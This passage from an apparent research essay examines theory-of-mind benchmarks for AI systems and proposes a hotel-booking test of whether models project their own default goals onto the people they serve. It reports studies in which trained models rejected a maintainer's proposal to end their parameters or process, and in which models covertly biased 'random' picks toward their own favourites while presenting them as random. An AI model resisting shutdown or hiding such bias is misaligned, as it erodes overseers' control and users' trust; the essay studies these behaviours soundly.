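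GPT-4-Turbo wrote the wrong answers. It received the right answers, but only the narrations up to the chosen moment. A wrong goal could be anything plausible that differed from the real one. For wrong beliefs, the model also received the real goal and had to propose other beliefs the wearer might have had while pursuing it, each with suitable next actions.

Suppose the wrong goals in the sewing example were to wrap a present and to repair a kite, and the wrong beliefs were that the thread is too short, that the needle is bent and that the cloth has a loose edge (all invented here). A viewer who can see that the woman is sewing can pick the right goal, but seeing this doesn't help with the beliefs, because someone who is sewing could hold any of them.

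Li and colleagues then filtered the questions. They removed wrong goals that were easy to spot because GPT-4-Turbo kept suggesting them, such as that the wearer was preparing for a class or a competition. They also removed questions in which the right answer stood out by its length or two answers were nearly identical. Next, they dropped questions that either GPT-4-Turbo or Meta's Llama 3.1 consistently got right without any information about the clip. Finally, they watched the remaining clips themselves and rejected flawed questions, such as those where a wrong answer was partly correct.

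About 6,400 clips reached the test that removed questions models could answer without seeing the clip. Afterward, 1,700 goal questions, 1,200 belief questions and 3,900 action questions remained. If each clip supplied about one question of each kind, the models had guessed the answers to roughly three-quarters of the goal questions and four-fifths of the belief questions from the wording alone.

Removing these questions left many in which the most plausible-sounding answer is wrong. Without the clip, GPT-4-Turbo scored only about 15% on the remaining goal questions, 18% on belief questions and 6% on action questions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) read these figures off EgoToM's charts in *Video-Only ToM*. A model that ignores the video and relies on what people usually do will therefore score below chance.

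### How people and models did

Li and colleagues report that most models scored above 80% on goals when given enough of the clip, compared with nearly 90% for people. The best models scored little more than 50% on beliefs and actions, while people scored 70% and 77%, respectively.

Only four people took the test, all Meta employees who knew nothing about the project, and they answered 225 of the questions. If those were evenly divided, there were about 75 of each kind, so their scores could easily be off by several points. An error of that size matters little for the gap of about 20 points on beliefs, but it makes the small gap on goals hard to interpret. The models' scores are also provisional, because Li and colleagues tested the models on 70% of the final questions while still checking the rest.

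Liu and colleagues later tested newer models on video alone. The models received still frames from the whole clip up to the chosen moment, while the people had watched only the last five seconds. The figures for people and GPT-4-Turbo come from EgoToM's charts and are approximate.

| Who answered | Goals | Beliefs | Next actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 89 | 71 | 77 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 83 | 45 | 42 |
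| GPT-4o | 68.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 46.7 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 35.6 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.0 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90.2 | 51.3 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 91.5 | 51.3 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B with VisionToM | 91.5 | 59.8 | 57.3 |

The best models now match people on goals but are still well behind them on beliefs. The difference in chance levels doesn't explain this, since Gemini 3 Flash Preview covers 87% of the distance between chance and a perfect score on goals but only 35% on beliefs.

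Liu and colleagues developed VisionToM, the method in the last row. They recorded a model's internal activity on ordinary frames and on frames altered to mislead it, and on right and wrong answers. They calculated corrections from the differences and added them to the model's activity while it answered new questions. The corrections raised the larger Qwen2.5 model's score by 16 points on beliefs and 20 on actions.

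Liu and colleagues calculated the corrections from 30% of EgoToM's questions and tested them on the other 70%. Both sets come from the same benchmark, so the corrections may partly reflect how GPT-4-Turbo words correct answers. But corrections learned on EgoToM also raised the smaller Qwen2.5 model's belief score on MMToM-QA from 47.0% to 64.3%, so wording is probably not the whole explanation.

The most recent results are less informative because they are mostly overall scores. *EgoOmniWorld* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down EgoToM results for only one model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and uses its own categories instead of EgoToM's three kinds of question. That model, which also processes sound, scored 55.95% overall, and 58.22% after training on the paper's new questions about existing first-person videos. MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 57.51%. An overall score is little guide to how well a model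 infers goals or beliefs separately. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores in the table, for example, range from 31% to 87% but would average about 51%.

### Why the order is reversed

Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMToM-QA with video alone, where it scored 47.0% on beliefs and 29.3% on goals. On EgoToM, the same model scored 35.6% on beliefs and 86.9% on goals. The reversal must therefore come mainly from the benchmarks, not the choice of models.

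Li and colleagues, who don't discuss MMToM-QA, give two reasons why goals are easier to infer in EgoToM. First, a goal is broad and doesn't depend much on the exact moment, so a viewer can work it out from almost any part of the clip, whereas a belief depends on details, such as whether the camera wearer has already checked a lawnmower's oil. Second, the wrong answers to the belief and action questions were written to fit the real goal, so they describe things that could easily have happened next.

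Their results support the first reason. People did as well on goals after watching five seconds as after 30. VideoLLaMA2-72B, one of the models in the original study, scored about 83% on goals from the end of the clip alone and 85% from the whole clip. Viewers probably often only need to recognise the activity. The researchers also accepted answers that described the wearer's goal for the whole clip, while a belief had to be one the wearer held at the chosen moment. But some goal questions require more. In one clip, the last frame fits several goals, and only the earlier actions show that the wearer is collecting and organising bundles of wheat.

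Comparing the two benchmarks suggests that the second reason also matters. In MMToM-QA, both possible goals are objects that someone might be searching for, so recognising the activity doesn't rule out the wrong one. A simple rule about containers, however, is enough to answer the belief questions. In both benchmarks, models do worse on the kind of question whose wrong answers are harder to rule out.

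This is only a comparison of two tests that differ in many other ways. EgoToM uses real videos and its goals are mostly activities, while MMToM-QA uses simulated videos and its goals are objects. Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the wrong answer choices.

Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, recorded people wearing camera glasses and tested whether other people and models could tell what the wearer would want a digital assistant to do. They wrote two multiple-choice questions for each recording, with the same right answer but different wrong ones. The three wrong answers were goals from other recordings, similar in meaning to the right answer in one question and dissimilar in the other. People scored 97% and the best model 91% when the wrong answers were dissimilar, and 93%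 and 84% when they were similar.

Closer wrong answers make goals harder to identify, but the effect was much smaller than the roughly 40-point gap between goals and beliefs on EgoToM. The effect might have been larger if the researchers had written the wrong answers for each video. For example, when the right answer was to search for how to train a dog to sit, the "similar" wrong answers included searching for how to take care of a tree, which a viewer who sees a dog can easily reject.

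Removing the answer options is another way to find out how much they matter. Liu and colleagues had models answer EgoToM's questions in their own words, and two copies of another language model judged the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers were true for 75.5% of the goal questions and 28.1% of the belief questions. But many of its answers about goals were uninformative. Only 20.2% were both true and informative, compared with 28.1% for beliefs.

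On this stricter measure, the model did worse on goals than on beliefs. For example, one of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers was that the video gave no information about the wearer's future goals and only showed a person painting a bench. This answer names no wrong goal, but it is useless to anyone who wants to know the right one. In a multiple-choice test, the model would only have to pick the option about painting.

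### An experiment that could decide it

Researchers could test whether beliefs are really harder to infer than goals by making the wrong answers equally close to the right one for both. They would ask about the goal and the belief at the same moments, give every question four options, and include both near and far wrong answers in each question.

A near wrong goal would have to fit the wearer's earlier actions and the right belief, just as EgoToM's wrong beliefs fit the right goal. If the woman with the needle is hemming a curtain, near wrong goals might be to mend a tear or to sew on a button. A far wrong belief, such as that the soup needs salt, would come from a different activity. The researchers could check that the near answers were equally close for goals and beliefs by having people read the narrations up to the chosen moment and rate how plausible each option was.

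If the wrong answers explain why goals are easier than beliefs in EgoToM, scores on the two should be about the same when both kinds of question have near wrong answers, and also when both have far ones. If beliefs are inherently harder, scores on them should be lower in both cases.

"To sew a piece of cloth" covers hemming, mending and sewing on a button, so the right answer has to be more precise when the wrong ones are near. To separate the two effects, the researchers should also test the precise goal with far wrong answers. If scores stay high there and fall only with near wrong answers, then the wrong answers caused the fall, not the precision of the goal.

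### Nobody asked the camera wearers

The experiment would still depend on a correct answer key. In EgoToM, the "true" goal is what GPT-4-Turbo inferred from what the wearer did next, which may differ from what the wearer wanted. Suppose a man goes to his garage to fix his bicycle, notices that his lawnmower has a flat tyre and repairs the mower instead. From the later narrations, GPT-4-Turbo might conclude that his goal was to repair the mower. A viewer who had correctly inferred that he was going to fix the bicycle would then be marked wrong, because the goal in the answer key had been inferred from the outcome.

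Li and colleagues' final check should have caught many such cases, because it required the right answer to be inferable from the video before the chosen moment. But it couldn't confirm what the wearer had in mind. Li and colleagues could also keep a question whose right answer was not very accurate, as long as the other options were worse. A high score on goals therefore shows that a model can choose the best available description of what someone is doing, which is not always the same as knowing what that person wants.

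For broad goals, this probably makes little difference, since someone ironing a shirt almost certainly wants it ironed. It matters more for beliefs. The narration records only that a woman trimmed a thread, but she may have thought it was too thick or frayed, or she may always trim her thread.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a camera wearer can have several beliefs at once and that counting only one as right is sometimes too rigid. They suggest also comparing models' choices with the range of answers people give. People got 30% of the belief questions wrong, and the answer key may be doubtful for some of those questions. If the key is less reliable for beliefs than for goals, that could also explain part of the gap between them.

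Veerabadran and colleagues, several of whom also worked on EgoToM, write that datasets such as Ego4D lack ground truth for goals. They therefore gave their 348 participants scripts, each with a goal fixed in advance. In one script, the participant puts an object in a recycling bin with a different kind of item in front of them, and the goal is to find out whether that second item can be recycled. The right answer therefore doesn't depend on what happens later. But the participants were acting out assigned goals, and someone really sorting rubbish might have wanted something else.

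Researchers could instead interrupt camera wearers at random moments and ask what they are trying to do and what they think is true. People don't always report their goals accurately, and the interruptions might change what they do next. But the answers would come from the wearers themselves, before anyone knew how the activity would end.

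## Why a belief test cannot show that an AI system separates its principal's goals from its own

EgoToM would not show whether a model confuses the camera wearer's goal with its own, even if every wearer had reported their goal, because nobody recorded what the model would have chosen in the wearer's place. MMToM-QA lacks this record too. It matters whether a system that books, buys or advises on someone's behalf separates that person's goals from its own, and a good score on a belief test doesn't show that it does.

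### Four observers

Suppose an AI system books hotel rooms for a company's staff. When it knows nothing about a guest, it picks a room with access to the club lounge. Tom has twice paid extra for the lounge, while Priya has twice turned it down to get a cheaper room. While Priya is on a plane, the company moves her booking to another hotel, and she doesn't hear about it.

We could ask a question about a false belief, such as which hotel Priya will name to the taxi driver. We could also ask what kind of room each guest wants. For this system, the question about Tom's room is a matched item and the question about Priya's is a conflict item.

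The table shows how four imagined observers would answer. All four would pick the lounge by default. An observer that doesn't track beliefs answers from the facts, and one that doesn't track goals answers from its own goals.

| Observer | Which hotel will Priya name? | What room does Tom want? | What room does Priya want? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracks beliefs and goals | Right | Right | Right |
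| Tracks beliefs, projects its own goal | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Ignores beliefs, tracks goals | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Ignores beliefs, projects its own goal | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

The observer that tracks beliefs but projects its own goal can work out that Priya will name the old hotel. It doesn't need to know what kind of room she likes, because the question assumes she wants to get to her hotel. Most false-belief tests also take the goal as given. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally wants her marble, and every belief question in MMToM-QA supplies a goal. This observer would pass any number of such tests, along with every goal question whose answer it would have chosen for itself, but it would still book Priya a room with a lounge because that is what it would want.

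A few belief tests, such as the one with the food trucks, don't specify the agent's goal. An observer that projected its own taste in food onto the student would misjudge some of his beliefs as well as his goal. But a low score on beliefs wouldn't show that a mistake about goals had caused it.

Adding goal questions helps only if enough of them are conflict items. An observer that always projects its own goals gets a score equal to the share of matched items. If its default is the lounge and 80 of 100 guests want the lounge, it scores 80%, which looks like good but imperfect understanding. If only 50 do, it scores 50%, which looks like guessing when there are two options, much as the 14-month-olds who gave everyone crackers seemed at first to be guessing. The share of matched items is probably often high, because language models learn from human writing and their defaults may often agree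 with what most people choose.

### What "its own goal" can mean

For a given kind of decision, we can define an AI system's own goal as what it chooses or recommends when it has no principal's goal to follow. This definition doesn't depend on whether the system wants anything or has an inner life. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious in *Value Leakage*, where they infer a model's "values" from its answers and behaviour and don't assume that it acts on them in other situations.

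The choice also has to depend on the content of the options. Some small language models pick whichever option comes first, so a tester has to swap the order before concluding that a model favours the lounge. The tester also needs more than one answer. For each of 242 questions, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses the probabilities that a model gives to every point on a rating scale instead of a single reply.

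A language model can project even if it only predicts text and has no goals, because projection requires only a default answer. A booking form with the lounge box already ticked has no goals, but a guest who overlooks the box still pays for the lounge. Likewise, if a system's default replaces what Priya's choices show about her, she gets the wrong room.

A better objection is that the default may be a guess about what most guests like. Recommending the lounge would then be sensible for a stranger, though not for Priya. A tester can check this by asking the model separately what it would choose and what most people would choose.

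### Defaults in hotel bookings

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) measured defaults of almost exactly this kind. They gave language models 240 choices between two hotel rooms. They told each model that the user relied on it to make all their decisions, but gave no other information about the user. They then fitted a formula much like the one with β in inverse planning.

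In this formula, a room's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight that the researchers estimate from the model's choices. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of one dollar off the price gives the model's *willingness to pay* for that feature, which is the price rise that would exactly cancel the feature's appeal. The table shows some of these figures in Hong Kong dollars, next to those that Masiero and colleagues (2015) obtained from people.

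| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |

All three models would spend far more than people would on the club and on a refundable booking, and less on the view. The formula described Gemini's choices best, with a fit of 0.92, compared with 0.63 for Llama, on a scale where 0 means the features explain nothing and 1 is perfect.

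These defaults depend partly on wording. When the researchers cut a phrase about breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the club, Llama's figure for club access fell from 1,874 to 864. A tester therefore has to measure the default using the same wording as in the questions about the principal.

Reusens and colleagues also gave the models information about the user. When told that the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini chose the cheapest room every time, so a plainly stated goal can completely override a default. Evidence from the user's past behaviour was less reliable. One example in which the user had picked the cheaper of two very different rooms lowered the figures for Llama and Gemini, but raised GPT-4o's figures for five of the six features. Three such examples lowered the figures overall for all three models. There was no real user,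 so the experiment can't show whether any of these choices were right.

Models can have default preferences about information sources as well as purchases. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models favour some sources over others, sometimes regardless of their content, and that simple instructions often fail to prevent this.

### Preferences about the system itself

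Other experiments test whether models have preferences about themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. In the basic task, the model received a list of good words, such as "love", and bad words, such as "war", and had to write one of two names after each, for example "GPT" or "Gemini". A model with no preference would favour its own name in 50% of its answers.

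On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87% to 98% of answers, depending on the model and its rival. But through OpenAI's programming interface for developers, GPT-4o favoured its own name in only 51% of answers against Claude and 53% against Gemini. Without the website's hidden instructions, the model apparently had no reliable information about which model it was. When asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

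Lehr and colleagues then added one line to the instructions. GPT-4o favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" in 94% of answers when the line said it was ChatGPT, and in 0.2% when the line said it was Gemini. The name alone doesn't explain this, because "You are not ChatGPT" did not have the same effect as "You are ChatGPT".

An association between a name and good words is not a goal, because we can't use it to predict which room the system would book or which of two outcomes it would bring about. Lehr and colleagues report that the bias also affected how models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies, which is closer to a goal because such evaluations can decide who gets a job. But this preference still follows the identity given in the instructions, so it may disappear or reverse when a developer changes a sentence in them.

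Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, had models choose between outcomes. They took five models with publicly available parameters and trained separate versions of each to use "I" to refer to different things, such as the model's parameters or its objective. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues, filtered so that none expressed a preference or recommended an action.

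In one test, a maintainer proposed permanently ending one of these things, and the model could approve or reject the proposal. In another, only three of the five could go into a new deployment, and the model ranked them. The table shows how much the training changed the models' choices, in percentage points averaged over the five models.

| What the model learned to call "I" | Rejecting a proposal to end it | Ranking it first to keep |
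| --- | --- | --- |
| Its parameters | +45 | +74 |
| The running process | +52 | +45 |
| Its family of models | +27 | +55 |
| Its objective | +8 | +46 |
| Its preferences | +24 | +4 |

(A running process can't move to a new deployment, so the ranking used its stored conversations instead. For the family of models, it used an archive of earlier versions.)

The ranking fits the definition of a system's own goal better than the other test, because nobody tells the model which things to keep. A model that rejects the maintainer's proposal may also be going against its principal. Either way, training with no mention of choices changed what the models chose, so a tester can't assume that a new version of a system has the same defaults as the last one.

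However, these are answers to hypothetical questions, and the researchers trained the models to describe themselves in unusual ways. The training on objectives never specified an objective and made the models only slightly more likely to reject a change of objective. The experiment also does not test whether a model that favours keeping its parameters would expect a user to care about those parameters.

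### Do models attribute their defaults to other people?

There is much less evidence on this question. No published study seems to have measured what a model chooses by default and then tested whether it attributes that choice to a person who has shown a different goal, though several come close.

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, looked for the false consensus effect in four older models, using stories that Ross, Greene and House had written for students. In one story, a class votes on whether to write papers alone or in groups. When told in the prompt that it had chosen to work alone, Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% of people would do the same. When told that it had chosen the group, it estimated that 40% would work alone. Averaged over four stories, this gap was about 8 points for GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, 14 for Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral, and 19 for people. The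 gap varied widely between stories, from 1 point to 41 for Mixtral.

Choi and colleagues assigned the choices because the models' free choices hardly varied. When each model played 40 different students, GPT-4 chose to write the paper alone for all 40. This is good evidence of a default, but the gaps show the effect of an assigned choice. The researchers say they also found the effect where free choices did vary. Still, the models were making estimates about the public, not judging one person whose behaviour they had seen.

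Models can give one answer for themselves and another for people in general, at least on a topic that people write about often. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) described someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. They asked six models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it?" On average, the models answered yes more than 90% of the time when asked what is right and what they do themselves, but only about half the time when asked what people do. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the models could make this distinction for a particular person, and they had too little human data to tell how accurate the predictions were.

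Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested predictions about particular people. An AI system interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and the adults then answered 25 questions about moral and social dilemmas. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of their answers correctly from the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always choosing the other participants' most common answer was correct 40.7% of the time.

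Another model checked 453 of GPT-5's errors. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's real choice over the other options, so GPT-5 had no evidence to ignore. In 31 cases, GPT-5 cited a relevant passage but drew the wrong conclusion. It tended in these cases to predict that people would follow rules, avoid conflict and meet every obligation, when they had been more pragmatic. Projection would produce this pattern if GPT-5's own default was to follow rules. But Su and colleagues didn't ask GPT-5 what it would choose, and it may instead have had too flattering a view of how people behave.

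An assistant can't observe its user's preferences directly. According to *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), it infers them from prompts, past behaviour and demographic information, which often leave a decision open. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models systematically fail to recognise when this has happened, and warns that an assistant might then do something the user hasn't authorised and present it as what the user prefers. The assistant could easily fill the gap with a default, but it could also make other errors. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a model that inferred people's values from their chats confused curiosity with a wish for control. It misread the evidence, which need not involve projection.

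### Knowing the goal and still acting on the default

Betley and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model's default affects what it does for a user. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models were more likely than chance to pick the activities they had said they liked. The bias remained even when the models could use a clock to make a random choice.

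Most replies presented the pick as random, sometimes even when a summary of the model's reasoning indicated that it had deliberately picked its favourite. Betley and colleagues call this *covert value leakage*, meaning that a model's values influence its answer against the user's wishes, without the model disclosing it.

Leakage is different from goal projection. The user wanted a random choice, and the summaries often indicated that the model was trying to make one. If asked what the user wanted, the model could therefore have answered correctly, but its pick would still have been biased. In the hotel example, such a system would say that Priya wants a cheap room and book the lounge anyway. A belief test would miss this failure, and so would a test of whether the system can state her goal.

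Betley and colleagues warn that many of the biases they found were small. They also developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies' models.

### Could an understanding of beliefs carry over to goals?

The argument about the four observers depends on the assumption that a system could track beliefs well and still project its own goal. Someone might reply that such a system is possible but unlikely. To answer a false-belief question, a system has to set aside what it knows, and to answer a conflict item, it has to set aside what it would choose. A system that had learned a general way of taking another person's point of view could do both. Getachew and Saparov claim more broadly that, in principle, a good model of the world should come with theory of mind, since other minds are part of the world.

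If this is right, a system's score on a belief test is evidence about whether it tracks goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four observers are equally common. Half of them track goals, and so do half of those that pass a false-belief test, so passing doesn't change the probability that a system tracks goals. Now suppose that the two abilities usually go together. Of every ten systems, four have both, four have neither, one tracks only goals, and one tracks only beliefs. Half still track goals, but four of the five that pass the belief test do, so passing raises the probability from 50% to 80%.

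The 80% figure depends on how often the two abilities occur together, which we can learn only by giving many systems both conflict items and belief questions. At 80%, one in five systems that pass the belief test would still project their own goals, and their belief scores would not distinguish them from the others.

Existing results give some reason to doubt that tracking beliefs is closely linked to separating another agent's goals from one's own. In MMToM-QA, an aid greatly improved GPT-4's answers about false beliefs, but its goal score was still slightly below chance. *S1CogBench* (2026) finds a similar gap between acting well and predicting what people do. A Qwen model earned more than any other openly available model in a task about choosing which information to uncover, but it predicted people's choices in that task worse than a method that treated every option as equally likely.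 Neither result is conclusive, because neither measured whether a model attributes its own goals to others.

The general view would have stronger support if, among many models that do equally well on questions with no people in them, those with better false-belief scores gave their own default less often on conflict items. It would be even more convincing to train a model only on false-belief questions, check that its defaults had not changed, and test it on conflict items before and after the training. If it projected less afterward, the ability would have carried over. If its belief score rose but it projected as often as before, it would be a real example of the observer that tracks beliefs and projects its own goal.

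## Building and scoring a test in which the principal's goal differs from the system's

A test to catch an AI system that projects its own goal onto the principal can start from Repacholi and Gopnik's experiment, in which the adult sometimes liked the food that the child didn't. The design that follows combines that idea with parts of other experiments, such as Woodward's choice between two toys in plain view and the false belief from the Sally-Anne test. A search found no published test that combines all of these, though some come close.

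### What the system would choose

The tester first offers the system a choice when it has no principal. Suppose a hotel has three kinds of room at the same price, one with access to the club lounge, one with a harbour view and one with a large bath. The tester repeatedly asks the system to pick one, listing the rooms in all six possible orders, and keeps this set of options only if the system nearly always picks the same room. Suppose it picks the room with lounge access.

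The tester should also look for options where the system's own choice differs from its prediction of what most guests would choose. The club lounge and the view are a promising pair because, in Reusens and colleagues' figures, people would pay more for the view, while all three language models would pay more for the lounge.

Models' choices are often one-sided enough for this purpose. When Choi and colleagues had GPT-4 play 40 students who had each received a traffic ticket with wrong information on it, GPT-4 contested the ticket every time. Claude 3 Opus contested it 20 times and paid the fine 20 times, so it apparently had no firm default. A question about the ticket couldn't detect projection in Claude, but it would be a useful control for measuring how well the model infers someone's goal when it has no strong preference of its own.

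Defaults also differ between models. In another story, the students had to decide whether to sign something. GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 signed every time, while Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral always refused. A question about a student who wanted to sign would be a matched item for GPT-4 and a conflict item for Claude, so the tester has to sort the items separately for each system. These differences also help the tester distinguish projection from difficulty, because models with different defaults will all tend to get an item wrong if it is just hard, but will each tend to give their own default if they project.

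### What the guest does

The tester then writes scenes in which a guest's actions reveal a goal. In one, Priya reads in a brochure that Blue rooms come with the lounge, Green rooms with the view and White rooms with the bath. All three are available, and she books a Green one. The scene never says that she wants a view. In a twin scene, Tom reads the same brochure and books a Blue room. The tester asks what each guest wants. The two scenes should be about equally hard for a system that has no default.

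All three rooms have to be available because a booking reveals little about a guest's preference when there is no alternative. The tester can add a few scenes in which only one kind of room is left and include "There is no way to tell" among the answers. A system that says the guest wants the lounge in these scenes is probably giving its default answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* reports failures that give reason to expect such mistakes.

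### Adding a false belief

A conflict item doesn't by itself test whether the system understands beliefs. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes a simplified programming language for modelling how people reason about minds. A program in this language can reproduce the 18-month-olds' success on the broccoli task without using the command that represents what someone thinks.

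To test goals and beliefs together, the tester writes a second version of each scene, in which the hotel has changed its rooms since printing the brochure. The system is told about the change, but the guest isn't. Priya still books a Green room for the view, although Green rooms now have the bath. Tom still books a Blue room for the lounge, although in his scene Blue rooms now have the bath.

| Scene | What the room really has | Answer if the system tracks goals and beliefs | Answer if it projects its own goal | Answer if it ignores the guest's belief |
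| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tom, true belief (matched) | Lounge | Lounge | Lounge | Lounge |
| Priya, true belief (conflict) | View | View | Lounge, wrong | View |
| Tom, false belief (matched) | Bath | Lounge | Lounge | Bath, wrong |
| Priya, false belief (conflict) | Bath | View | Lounge, wrong | Bath, wrong |

The change to Priya's room must not involve the lounge, because if Green rooms now came with the lounge, a system that projected its own goal onto her would give the same wrong answer as a system that ignored her belief.

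A system could still get every answer in the table right by repeating what the brochure says about the room. To detect this, some further scenes should have Priya hear about the change before booking. She then books whichever room now has the view, so repeating the brochure gives the wrong answer.

### An answer that is neither party's goal

The test includes the bath as a third answer because, with only the lounge and the view to choose from, every mistake about Priya would look like projection. A system that says she wants a bath when her belief is true has simply made an error, since nothing in the scene suggests it. If her belief is false, the same answer may also mean that the system went by what the room really has. The tester can estimate how often this happens by comparing the rates of bath answers in the two versions.

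*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses wrong answers in a similar way to study what models understand about another viewer's perspective. In its pictures, a toy monkey sits behind a card. If the card reads "81" from the camera's side, the right answer for the monkey is "18". A model can instead answer "81", the camera's view; "78", which looks similar to the right answer; or "87", which is unrelated.

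Across 103 models, 76% of answers repeated the camera's view and only 9% were right. About 8% were the similar-looking answer and 5% the unrelated one. Random guessing would have produced about 25% of each, so the models were not just guessing.

It is less clear why the models gave the camera's view. In a separate test, 24 models recognised 90% of the time that the monkey saw something different, but scored only 26%, barely above chance, when asked to rotate the card without considering the monkey. Many of them may have known that the monkey's view was different, failed to work out what it was, and fallen back on their own. Similarly, a system that answers "the lounge" for Priya doesn't necessarily assume that she shares its taste. If it also fails the control items without a default, it has a more general difficulty with inferring goals.

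### Published tests that come near

The nearest published test is part of the benchmark in *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026). In one scene, Ayaka tastes a carrot and a cookie with disgust and broccoli with pleasure, then asks for more food. The model reads that it likes cookies and dislikes carrots and broccoli, and has to say which food it would hand her. The options are broccoli, cookies, a carrot and an orange, so two of the wrong answers are neither party's favourite.

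The 22 models averaged about 60% on questions of this kind, compared with about 95% on questions about a person with more than one desire. Human annotators agreed on the answer to every question. Two older models scored below the chance level of 25%, with Llama 2 7B under 20% and Qwen 7B under 5%. They may have been handing over their own favourite, but accuracy scores don't show whether a model's wrong answer was the cookies or the carrot.

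The questions also differ from the design above. They assign the model a preference instead of measuring one, and they have no matched items. Ayaka's face and words reveal her taste, so the model doesn't have to infer her goal from a choice. The model also has to say what it would hand over, not what she wants, so it could identify her preference correctly and still answer wrong.

*ToMBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark, also has questions about differing desires. Other tests involve helping someone. In *MindHelper* (2026), a robot has to infer an unstated goal from behaviour such as searching for an object, and then complete the step that the person can't. In a separate task, it has to correct false beliefs, but only when they get in the person's way. *MindZero* (2026) uses a household task in which a helper updates its guess about a person's goal as it watches them. Both are good tests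 of inference from actions, but neither compares the person's goal with what the helper would choose for itself.

### Scoring the answers

The numbers in the following examples are invented to illustrate the scoring.

Suppose a test has 80 matched items and 20 conflict items. One system always assumes the principal shares its goal. Another infers the principal's goal from the evidence and is right three-quarters of the time on both kinds of item.

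| System | Matched items right | Conflict items right | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always projects | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| Sound observer | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% |

The projector gets the highest overall score, though it has learned nothing about any guest. The tester should therefore report scores for the two kinds of item separately, and preferably use equal numbers of each.

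Now suppose that a system answers 100 matched items and 100 conflict items, each with two choices, and gets 95% and 65% right. The difference of 30 points is an estimate of how often it projects. To see why, assume that on each item the system either tries to infer the guest's goal or falls back on its own. Let r be the share of items on which it falls back, and let a be its accuracy on the rest. Falling back gives the right answer to every matched item and the wrong answer to every conflict item, so

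score on matched items = r + (1 − r) × a

score on conflict items = (1 − r) × a

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only r, which equals 0.30. The score on conflict items then gives a = 0.65 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.93. On this assumption, the system doesn't try to infer the goal on three items in ten, and infers it correctly on about 93% of the rest.

With only 100 items of each kind, some of the difference may be luck. The standard error of the difference is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 100 + 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 100), or about 0.052. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 20 to 40 points. Halving its width would take about four times as many items. The calculation assumes the items are independent, so 100 scenes about the same three rooms would provide less evidence than 100 scenes about different choices.

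The estimate depends on the assumption that a is the same for both kinds of item. If conflict items are harder for some other reason, the system will appear to project more than it does. A third answer provides a check. Here are two systems that each get 65 of 100 conflict items right in scenes where the guest's belief is true.

| System | Guest's goal | System's own goal | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
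| A | 65 | 33 | 2 |
| B | 65 | 18 | 17 |

If plain errors fall equally often on the two wrong answers, about as many "own goal" answers as "neither" answers are plain errors. Subtracting the "neither" rate from the "own goal" rate gives an estimated projection rate of 31% for system A and 1% for system B. System A should then score about 96% on matched items, and system B about 66%. If their actual scores differ greatly from these, the assumption about errors is probably wrong. For example, so few people may want a large bath that even a confused system avoids that answer.

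The difference can also be negative. A system that has learned to give everyone the opposite of its own choice would do well on conflict items and badly on matched ones. Similarly, a child who keeps the crackers would seem to understand the adult's preference when the adult wants broccoli.

The tester can calculate the projection rate separately for true and false beliefs. If the rate is 10% when the guests are right about the rooms and 30% when they are wrong, the system seems to fall back on its own goal more often when it also has to consider a mistaken belief. A test with only true beliefs would miss the higher rate.

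### How the test can go wrong

The easiest mistake is to state the goal in the prompt. If the scene says that Priya loves looking at ships, the system can read her goal instead of inferring it from her actions. *Loyal Agents* (2026), for example, instructs the model to choose what best serves the user's stated goals and not to be swayed by other parties. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model serves a goal under pressure, but it doesn't test whether the model can infer one.

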